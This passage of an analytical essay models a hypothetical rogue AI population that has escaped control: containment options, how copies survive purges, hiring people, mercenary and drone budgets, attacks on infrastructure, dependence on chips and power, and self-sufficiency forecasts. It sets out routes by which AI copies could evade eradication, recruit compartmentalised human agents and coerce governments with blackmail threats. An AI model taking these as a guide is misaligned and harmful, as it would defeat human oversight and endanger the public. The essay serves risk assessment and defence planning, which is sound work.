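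An internet shutdown could affect nearly every copy, but it would not delete any of them. Vermeer describes it as containment, and people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers both the birth rate and the removal rate. Copies on rented machines would be affected most, because they could neither earn money nor pay their bills. Copies on hijacked machines pay no rent, so they could wait for the connection to return. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also lose a network they depend on.

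#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. However, each explosion would produce a field of at least 75 per cent of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

At the pulse's maximum field strength, a wire one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, which can destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. Large data centres may be similarly well shielded, so the pulse could wreck the power grid but leave the most useful chips intact. Losing power might still stop those chips, but it would also severely hamper the people fighting the AI. Nobody knows what share of an AI population would survive, because the only real test would be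 to set off a pulse.

The United States could launch such an attack without help, but other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be viable. If defenders know which data centre is running the AI, they could cut its power instead.

#### Purpose-built AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine the way the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power that rogue copies could otherwise use, which would lower M. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the copies, which would raise the removal rate.

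Either could in theory reach any machine that the rogue copies could break into, without its owner's cooperation. Hunters would have an important advantage, because they could run on whole data centres while the rogue copies had to find chips wherever they could. But hunters might need as much independence as the rogue copies to beat them, and people could then lose control of the hunters too. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though they are still highly speculative.

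Vermeer also recommends that governments plan together before a crisis. With agreements in place, many countries could take local measures at the same time, such as disconnecting a network or cutting power to a data centre. This seems a better use of effort than preparing for an electromagnetic pulse, since most of a large AI population's computing power would be in buildings with known owners.

### Containing a population without eradicating it

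If defenders cleared every cloud data centre, about 2,500 to 21,000 copies of small models could still run on home devices, based on the earlier hardware estimates. Together they would have 4 to 8 per cent of the population's former computing power.

Some copies can survive even if the average removal rate is higher than the birth rate. Suppose that M is one million and copies grow by 50 per cent a month. Places with room for 900,000 copies have a removal rate of 60 per cent. The other places, with room for 100,000, have a removal rate of only 10 per cent, perhaps because a government refuses to cooperate. The average across all the room available is 55 per cent. But in the sheltered places the population levels off at

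100,000 × (1 − 10/50) = 80,000 copies

Wijk could therefore have been right in 2024 that rogue AI might survive a worldwide purge, even if its maximum population stayed low. Eighty thousand copies would be a serious criminal problem, but less than a tenth of what the same income and hardware could support if nobody removed any. Limiting the population offers less protection if a few hundred copies are enough to help somebody build a weapon.

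Defenders would also have to keep removing copies from the exposed places indefinitely, because the sheltered copies would keep trying to spread. If defenders let the removal rate in the exposed places drop from 60 to 30 per cent, those places alone could support 360,000 copies.

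## What it could do in the physical world

Copies that survived a worldwide purge would still be software, so they could affect the physical world only by getting people to act for them, controlling machines already connected to a network, or running robots of their own.

### Hiring and persuading people

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can search for workers, post a task and pay through the site without a person operating it. The site now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

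It is hard to tell how much of the hiring is done by AI. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings visible on 20 February. A third of them came through interfaces built for software, although a person could have been behind any of these. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October an MIT researcher counted 779 listings, of which 87 per cent were labelled "human" and only 9 per cent were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. But these labels are weak evidence, because in February every listing that came through the software interfaces was also labelled "human".

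Workers are cheap and ask few questions. The median price in February was $25 per worker, and the median listing drew 29 applications. One worker in Porto earned €9 for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall and filming it, without being given a reason. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes this way, using workers who may not know that their task is part of one.

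Some of the February listings were for fake accounts, impersonation or reconnaissance. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm, so a marketplace could easily block the crudest abuse. RentAHuman had no such rules at the time.

Managing staff is harder for an AI than paying people to run errands. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how, in 2026, the start-up Andon Labs gave $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired two people. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. People at Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and were the staff's legal employers, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s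 Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

An AI may not always need to pay people to act for it. In 2021 a mentally ill man, Jaswant Singh Chail, told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later found him on royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted on his plan. The case shows that a chatbot can embolden someone who already has a plan, which is much easier than turning an ordinary person into an attacker.

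Human organisers have shown how much a distant employer can achieve. In March 2024, men recruited online for the Russian mercenary company Wagner burned a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine, though police soon caught them. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked strategic bombers at several Russian airfields with 117 small drones hidden in lorries. The drivers who took the lorries deep into Russia apparently did not know what they were carrying. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and Ukraine's agents had to assemble the equipment on the ground.

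### What a fighting force costs

Wagner is a useful guide to the price of hired soldiers because its customers' payments are partly public. Putin said that Russia spent $1.01 billion on Wagner's upkeep between May 2022 and May 2023, and another $1.29 billion on insurance payments for its fighters (Meduza's *Putin says Wagner Group was ‘fully financed’ by Russian government* (2023)). Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, deployed 25,000 men in his mutiny that June (Ukrainska Pravda, 2023). That works out to about $40,000 per fighter for upkeep, or $92,000 with insurance. Wagner had more men than this for part of the year, which would lower the figure. Including the ammunition it got from the Russian army would raise it, though Prigozhin complained that the army was withholding ammunition (The Moscow Times' *Putin Reveals Russia Paid $1Bln to Wagner Group in Past Year* (2023)).

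Wagner charged Mali's government $10 million a month, according to The North Africa Post's *Wagner's long shadow*. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Wagner had 1,000 fighters there, which works out to $120,000 per fighter a year. The Sentry's *Mercenary Meltdown* describes the campaign as a series of failures.

Local insurgents cost far less. United Nations monitors estimated in early 2024 that al-Shabaab had 7,000 to 12,000 fighters. Two conflicting estimates of the group's spending both come from the Hiraal Institute, a Somali think tank. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Al-Shabaab’s Spending Priorities* cites about $26 million a year, including ammunition, while Garowe Online's *How Al-Shabaab spends millions of dollars on purchasing weapons* cites a planned $100 million, about a quarter of it for arms. Dividing these figures by the number of fighters gives about $2,000 to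 $14,000 per fighter.

Recruiting people is what a rogue AI population could do best in the physical world. The Wagner mercenary group advertised jobs paying almost $3,000 a month in more than a dozen languages, and about 120,000 people saw the posts, according to Stanford CISAC, a security research centre. AI copies could write such posts and answer every applicant.

Training and command depend more on people. Al-Shabaab trained 1,100 new fighters between September and November 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2025). Some recruits now get only two weeks of training before combat, while specialists get three months. Eighteen senior leaders and 29 regional ones direct the fighters. The group also recruits by force. In November 2024 it made seven clan leaders provide 100 recruits, along with $100,000, 100 camels and 300 sheep. An AI that exists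 only online has nobody to send if clan leaders refuse such a demand.

### Machines that are already connected

A population good at breaking into computers could damage industrial equipment without hiring anyone. Hackers have done this before, but rarely, and the effects have mostly been short:

| Date | Target | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges wrecked | Months |
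| 2014 | German steelworks | Heavy damage after a blast furnace failed to shut down properly | Not public |
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity companies | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv | Part of the city without power | About an hour |
| January 2024 | Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine | About 600 apartment buildings without heating in freezing weather | About two days |
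| December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar sites in Poland | Control equipment damaged | No loss of power |

The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly in 2015 because their staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. The attackers had spent at least six months preparing for an outage that lasted a few hours. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more lasting harm to Ukraine's grid than Russian hackers did.

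An attack does longer-lasting damage when it breaks equipment that is hard to replace. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent to its controls. A large transformer can take two years or more to replace, though no known cyberattack has destroyed one.

AI could increase the number of attacks more than the harm each one does. A human team can prepare against only a few companies at a time, but thousands of copies could work on hundreds of utilities in parallel and strike them all on the same day. There would be too few repair crews, so outages that would have lasted hours could last days or weeks. That would reach the second level of military significance, disruption of a state's infrastructure. A rogue population could also build this kind of force alone more easily than any other, since GPT-6.2 Astra has already taken over a well-protected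 simulated network. However, utilities use many different kinds of equipment, and an attacker who can't practise on the real plant may trigger a safety shutdown instead of lasting damage.

### Robots

Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that are fixed to the floor and repeat one job, so a hijacker could use them to ruin products or injure workers but could not make them leave the building. Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, though production has probably grown a good deal since.

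A robot's usefulness depends heavily on how rarely it fails. Suppose a humanoid packing car parts handles each one correctly 96 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get ten parts in a row right about two thirds of the time. That may be good enough in a factory where people nearby can fix mistakes, but much less so for a robot working alone in a hostile place.

A rogue population might be able to direct robots without a model built specially for robotics. In Google's 2022 SayCan project, a general-purpose language model helped choose each step of a robot's tasks from a list of skills the robot already had. Robots directed this way would still need repairs and charged batteries.

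If the AI population bought robots, it would depend on their makers for software updates and spare parts, and a maker that became suspicious could withhold both. Hijacking robots might be quicker. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could have let one infected robot take over others nearby. Cold Takes also raises the possibility that AI systems could get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. A hijacked fleet could do harm on the first day, but it would shrink as batteries ran down and owners locked their machines away.

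### What the middle income would buy

Under the middle income estimate, the copies have $220 million to $580 million a year left after paying for their own computing power. Each row below assumes that the population spends all of this on one thing. The insurgent figure uses the top of the price range for al-Shabaab. For drone prices, Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts Russia's long-range Shahed drone at as little as $35,000, and Just Security puts a small piloted attack drone at $300 to $400.

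| Purchase | Price | For $220 million | For $580 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercenaries, at Wagner's price in Mali | $120,000 a year | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Mercenaries, at Wagner's cost in Ukraine with insurance | $92,000 a year | 2,400 | 6,300 |
| Insurgents, at al-Shabaab's cost | $14,000 a year | 16,000 | 41,000 |
| Long-range attack drones | $35,000 each | 6,300 | 16,600 |
| Small attack drones | $400 each | 550,000 | 1.45 million |

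Small drones look most impressive, but even half a million in a warehouse threaten nobody until someone takes them close to a target. Ukraine made about 3 million in 2025, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to them. There, 160 companies build the drones under the government's protection, and soldiers carry them to the front.

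Long-range drones need fewer people near the target, but states launch far more of them than the population could. The population could launch 17 to 45 a day. Ukraine's president said in March that Russia was launching 350 to 500 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026). At the same price per drone, Russia's launches would cost $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion a year, and they have not defeated Ukraine. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 for each target it hits. At that rate, the population could hit 630 to 1,660 targets a year, or two to five a day. Hitting that many power stations and fuel depots in a country with weak air defences would cause a national emergency.

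Judged by money alone, the middle income is enough for the third level, sustained conflict with a state. It would pay for several thousand mercenaries, or for more insurgents than al-Shabaab has. It is far too little for the fourth level, the defeat of states, unless the state is very weak or the population gets a weapon of mass destruction. In practice, a population without an allied armed group would probably stay at the second level, because the third requires a force that can survive a government's counterattack.

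### What money does not buy

The Somali branch of Islamic State had most of what such a budget could buy, on a smaller scale. By late 2024 it had about 1,000 fighters, more than 100 drones and a fortified mountain base, on an income of about $4 million a year. The regional government of Puntland then assembled about 4,000 soldiers for an offensive against it. Officials told the UN Security Council's panel that the offensive had killed around 900 fighters, 30 per cent of them in air strikes by foreign partners. After 11 months, Puntland's president declared the group eliminated, though by some unofficial estimates a small force remains.

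The group could train fighters and store weapons at its base, but the base also gave its enemies somewhere to attack. A rogue population would face the same problem as soon as it gathered people in one place. Renting land would not give it the loyalty of the people living there or the right to keep the army out. Al-Shabaab has held territory for years by taxing and policing it, but even its leaders recently told fighters not to gather in large groups because of air strikes.

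Air defence would help, but the most capable systems are not on open sale. Only governments can buy Patriot radars and launchers, and each missile costs over $3 million, so the whole middle budget would buy fewer than 200. Ukraine's new interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 and succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, but they are meant for slow drones, not jets and ballistic missiles. They also give a rogue population's opponents an advantage, because a government that uses two interceptors to stop each Shahed spends less than a third of what the Shahed cost.

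Secrecy gets harder with every person hired. Suppose each recruit has a 1 per cent chance per year of going to the police. With 100 recruits, the chance that none does so within a year is 37 per cent. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000. An AI could limit the damage by giving each person a separate contact and a small part of the plan, and the administrative work would not tire it. But if no recruit understands the whole plan, nobody on the spot can repair it when it goes wrong, and fighters who must act together will meet one another despite having separate contacts.

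Paying an armed group also doesn't guarantee that it will obey. Russia had its own police and courts and spent over $2 billion on Wagner in a year, but Wagner still attacked the Russian army. An AI population without trusted lieutenants would have even less control over a commander who decided to keep the weapons and the money.

### Is robotics a barrier?

Some AI safety researchers think that a lack of capable robots would limit the first AI systems that are slightly smarter than people. Such systems would lose any physical contest with people, so they would be vulnerable to shutdown if caught. These researchers also doubt that the systems could manipulate people on a large scale, and they think the danger becomes catastrophic only once robots can do the physical work that people do now.

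Others answer that convincing people is enough. An AI could run a company the size of a country without any progress in robotics, and an escaped AI could get soldiers and weapons by allying with a rogue state. Krook's argument about hired workers supports this view at a much smaller scale. History also supports it, since generals and gang leaders mostly act through other people.

The two sides are partly talking about different levels of harm. Researchers who see robotics as a barrier are mostly talking about human extinction or a complete takeover, and they accept that AI could cause localised disasters before then. Their opponents mostly argue that AI could gain substantial power. For crime and sabotage, the evidence clearly favours the view that persuasion is enough, because strangers already do unexplained errands for a few dollars and commit arson for people they know only online.

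Human leaders have sustained conflicts through persuasion, but usually with the help of things an AI would lack, such as a shared cause, family ties and the threat of violence from men who are already loyal. An AI might find substitutes. It could talk to every fighter every day, which no general can do, and it could hide behind a human figurehead so that recruits never learned they were serving an AI. Nobody has tested whether these methods would hold a unit together in combat. The best-documented attempt so far by an AI to manage people over months is Luna's supervision of two shop assistants, but the difficulties Luna had are a poor guide to how far more capable models would perform.

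Robots would remove the problem of loyalty, but their supply is limited. A basic Unitree humanoid costs roughly $16,000. At that price, the middle income would buy 14,000 to 36,000 humanoids, more than the world shipped in 2025. They run for about two hours on a charge. Until factories make many more and machines can repair them, an army of robots would need a large human staff, and the population would have to recruit and keep those people as well.

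## How far it depends on power, networks and chips that people run

A rogue AI population would need people to maintain any robots it bought and the computers that run its copies. People currently do nearly all the work of generating electricity, cooling chips, mending network links and replacing worn parts, so a population that badly damaged human society would also endanger itself.

### What a running copy needs

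One of Wijk's 160-chip installations draws more than 100 kilowatts day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which fans or pumps have to carry away. If the cooling stops, the chips slow down and then switch off. The servers must also stay connected to each other and to the internet, where the copies earn money.

Network equipment is fairly reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches and 0.051 per cent of the switches fail each month. With one link per chip, a population with 100,000 chips would lose about 57 links a month. Most of these are quick to fix, but someone has to go to the rack to fix them.

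Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The average server was down only 0.5 per cent of the time, or seven minutes a day, but engineers were there to maintain it. One fault took 23 hours to clear. Another lasted 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone to reset the chip. A tornado also disrupted the power supply and shut down the whole system.

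A population that rents its chips gets this maintenance as part of the price. The cloud company's technicians replace broken servers for every customer without needing to know who the customer is. Copies on hijacked machines rely on the machines' owners in the same way. The population would have to hire and trust its own technicians only for hardware it has bought.

### How often chips fail

The longest record of chip failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 of its chips. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined chip life. Together, these figures suggest that about 4 per cent of the chips failed each year. Chips at the top of each cabinet, which got the least cooling, failed most often.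 Even this failure rate took a lot of human work, since engineers had to rework the chips' assemblies twice and their circuit boards once.

Newer chips seem to fail more often. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. SpaceDaily reports an annual failure rate of 9 per cent from Meta's work on Llama. That is about half the annual rate for all interruptions, so it probably counts only faults in the chips themselves.

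Meta has since published data from a job on about 32,000 chips. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78 per cent of them caused by hardware. With eight chips in a server, that is about eight hardware faults a year for every 100 chips, close to the earlier figure. Some of these faults need only a restart, so fewer chips are lost for good.

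*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 per cent of IBM's servers crashed each month, and 5 per cent in the worst case. Meta's job had about 5.4 hardware faults a month for every 100 servers, but IBM's figure leaves out faults that did not crash a server. The main cause of the crashes was failure of the board that holds a server's chips, which the supplier usually had to repair or replace. IBM keeps about 10 per cent of its servers spare for this reason. Without repairs, a loss of 2 per cent a month would remove about 22 per cent of the servers in a year, along with all eight chips in each.

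AI copies could do part of the maintenance themselves, such as finding faults, but replacing a burnt-out board takes physical work. Meta's fault-finding software identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 failures caused deliberately.

People who doubt the economics of AI often say that chips last three years at most under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this claim to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, probably from a paid interview. On the Titan supercomputer, more than 95 per cent of the best-cooled chips lasted three years. Goedecke also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

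Chips go out of date sooner than they break. Epoch AI finds that the median time between a modern AI chip's release and its last use in training a leading model is 3.9 years. Amazon spreads the cost of AI hardware over five years and some other companies over six, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. A rogue AI population could keep running chips that lawful developers no longer use, but these would need more electricity than newer chips to do the same work.

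### Who makes the replacements

Very few companies can make new AI chips. Nvidia's are by far the most widely used, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap without seriously threatening its lead. Google and Amazon design their own chips. But nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the fast memory that goes next to the chips.

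A rogue population could not build a substitute for this supply chain in secret, and governments that wanted to control new chips would have only a handful of companies to deal with. Used chips are harder to control because they are scattered among many owners. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that each new generation of chips lowers the value of older ones, and that a chip becomes nearly worthless once its electricity costs more than its work brings in. A population that stole electricity could still use such chips. But the paper points out that buyers of used chips also need power, cooling, networking and expertise, and that the companies that have these are often the ones selling.

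### Five years without new chips

Suppose that a population owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and can't replace or repair any of them. If a fraction f fails each year, then after t years it has

100,000 × (1 − f)ᵗ

The table uses Titan's rate, Meta's rate and IBM's average rate without repairs. It counts every failure as permanent, which overstates the loss, but leaves out wear, which would make old chips fail faster.

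| Years | 4% a year (Titan) | 9% a year (Meta) | 22% a year (IBM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 96,000 | 91,000 | 78,000 |
| 2 | 92,200 | 82,800 | 60,800 |
| 3 | 88,500 | 75,400 | 47,500 |
| 4 | 84,900 | 68,600 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 81,500 | 62,400 | 28,900 |

At Meta's failure rate, the population would still have more than 60 per cent of its hardware after five years. Better software or smaller models might well get 10 per cent more work out of each chip every year, which would be enough to keep the same number of copies running. Cutting off the supply of chips is therefore a very slow way to get rid of a population that already has some.

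The population's share of the world's computing power would fall much faster. It starts at 0.25 per cent of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. If that stock doubles every year, the share falls fifty-fold in five years, to about 0.005 per cent. Broken chips account for a factor of only 1.6, and the rest comes from other people buying new chips.

Small, scattered sites would suffer more from failures than the table suggests. Wijk's model fills 10 terabytes of memory, so it needs at least 16 of the 20 servers in its installation. At IBM's average crash rate, with no repairs, five servers would have failed after about 14 months on average, leaving too few to hold the model. The other 15 would still work, but somebody would have to drive them to another site and combine them with the working servers there, or the population would have to switch to a smaller model.

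### Whether open war would be self-defeating

Some AI safety researchers think this dependence would keep an AI population from starting a war even if it could do great harm, because the war would destroy what the population needs to survive. A war at the third or fourth level of military significance would kill or scatter the people who run power stations and could close the few factories that make chips. Governments would also cut the power wherever they suspected copies were running. Cotra and RAND's researchers make the same point about extinction.

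This is a good argument against total war but a weak one against limited attacks. Suppose an AI population has its chips spread evenly over ten countries and cuts the power in one of them. It loses the use of a tenth of its hardware, about as much as it would lose to chip failures in a year at Meta's rate, and it may get that hardware back when the power returns. If it has no copies in the target country, it loses almost nothing.

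A small population could also keep running even if parts of civilisation stopped working. At 670 watts each, 100,000 H100-equivalents use 67 megawatts, which a single hydroelectric dam could supply. Some people argue that such plants could run for weeks or months without staff, and that solar panels would last much longer. But if panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, the population would need batteries for the night and about 340 megawatts of panels, covering several square kilometres. A site like that would be easy to find and bomb, so the population would depend less on the grid but lose its best protection, which is being scattered.

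People depend on the same power grids and networks as escaped AI, so defenders would hesitate to shut them down. A month without power would kill hospital patients and cut off water supplies, while an AI copy whose weights are stored on a disk would lose only time. But once people had accepted that harm and shut off the power, they would have the advantage, because the copy couldn't turn it back on, and people could choose which buildings to reconnect and wipe the disks first.

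The population might also get what it wanted by only threatening an attack. A threat to destroy every grid it runs on would be hard to believe, unless its goals gave it no reason to care about surviving. A threat against one country's grid would be much more believable, especially if the population had already caused a short blackout there. That country might agree to stop removing copies, but other countries would have strong reasons to continue, and negotiating would give investigators messages to trace. Like human blackmailers, the population would do best with demands that were less damaging to meet than to resist.

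An AI population could instead wait until robots can run power stations, mines and chip factories. How realistic this is depends on how soon robots can do that work.

### When AI could do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a strict test of self-sufficiency. A set of AI systems, together with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, passes if it could keep making copies indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks AI might pass this test within five years and is more likely than not to pass it within ten.

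The forecast assumes that AI companies and chipmakers will automate their own work as soon as they can, because it is profitable, and that regulation and habit will delay them by a couple of years at most. It also assumes that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. Cotra allows for a second path without large numbers of robots, in which very capable AI designs tiny machines that build copies of themselves from common materials, as bacteria do.

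The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees strongly. In a conversation with Cotra, he gave AI self-sufficiency less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening, and put his median date 50 years away (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week won't be worth building in large numbers. He also expects it to remain cheaper for specialised machines to do 99 per cent of a job and a person to do the rest. Those people would be spread over every mine, forest and telephone line in the economy.

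Lee thinks chip factories would be the hardest thing for AI to run without people. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge, or that AI will become good enough at learning that it can work it out by trial and error.

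The supply of robots gives some support to both of them. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. But a shortage of precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. At the current growth rate, output would reach that limit around the start of 2028. Building 100 million robots, the low end of Lee's range, would take 200 years at that limit, but Epoch AI expects the makers of these parts to expand.

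Once robots can build more robots, growth could be rapid. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. Binder assumes that AI can do people's mental work and robots can do the physical work, which is most of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Even then, the economy would take time to reach that speed, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too little of the machinery and metal that new factories need.

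An AI population might not need to be fully self-sufficient to survive a war. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, and she wants someone to track that number over time. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI population could perhaps hire or coerce all of them. The middle estimate of its income would already pay for that many mercenaries. Lee agrees that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replaced them. But he thinks it would still need tens of millions of people, most of whom would have to cooperate.

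A population waiting for these dates would shrink if it couldn't replace its chips. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall to 39,000 by Cotra's ten-year date and to fewer than 1,000 by Lee's median date. Probably none would be left by then, since few electronics last 50 years. Waiting is realistic only if self-sufficiency comes soon or the population can keep renting and buying chips. Even then, companies and governments would own the robots and factories, so the population would have to seize or copy a whole industry before it could stop depending on people.

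### What self-sufficiency would do to the two ceilings

If a population did control such an industry, its absolute ceiling would no longer depend on how much it could steal or how many chips it could find. Building its own chips and power stations would raise M, the limit that income and hardware set in the growth model. If its industry doubled every year, so would M, until the industry ran short of energy, materials or land.

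But growth that depends on building factories is much slower than growth by copying files. Doubling every year means growing only about 1.3 per cent a week, compared with 10 per cent in the first example of a growing population. People could cancel that growth by destroying half of the population's industry each year, and mines and chip factories can't be hidden or moved. A self-sufficient population would therefore be easier to bomb, though much harder to stop by cutting off its supplies.

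The relative ceiling might not rise at all, because lawful companies would have the same technology and far more factories to start with. If both sides doubled their AI capability every year, a population with 0.2 per cent of the world's total would still have 0.2 per cent a decade later. If people were more cautious and doubled theirs only every two years, the population would catch up in about 18 years, assuming nobody attacked it in the meantime.

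The rogue population's share could grow much more quickly if lawful AI systems stopped obeying people. Cotra describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency in which every country relies on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Those systems would start out under human control. If they stopped obeying, they would count as rogue by definition, and the rogue share could go from a fraction of 1 per cent to a majority without the rogue population building any chips.
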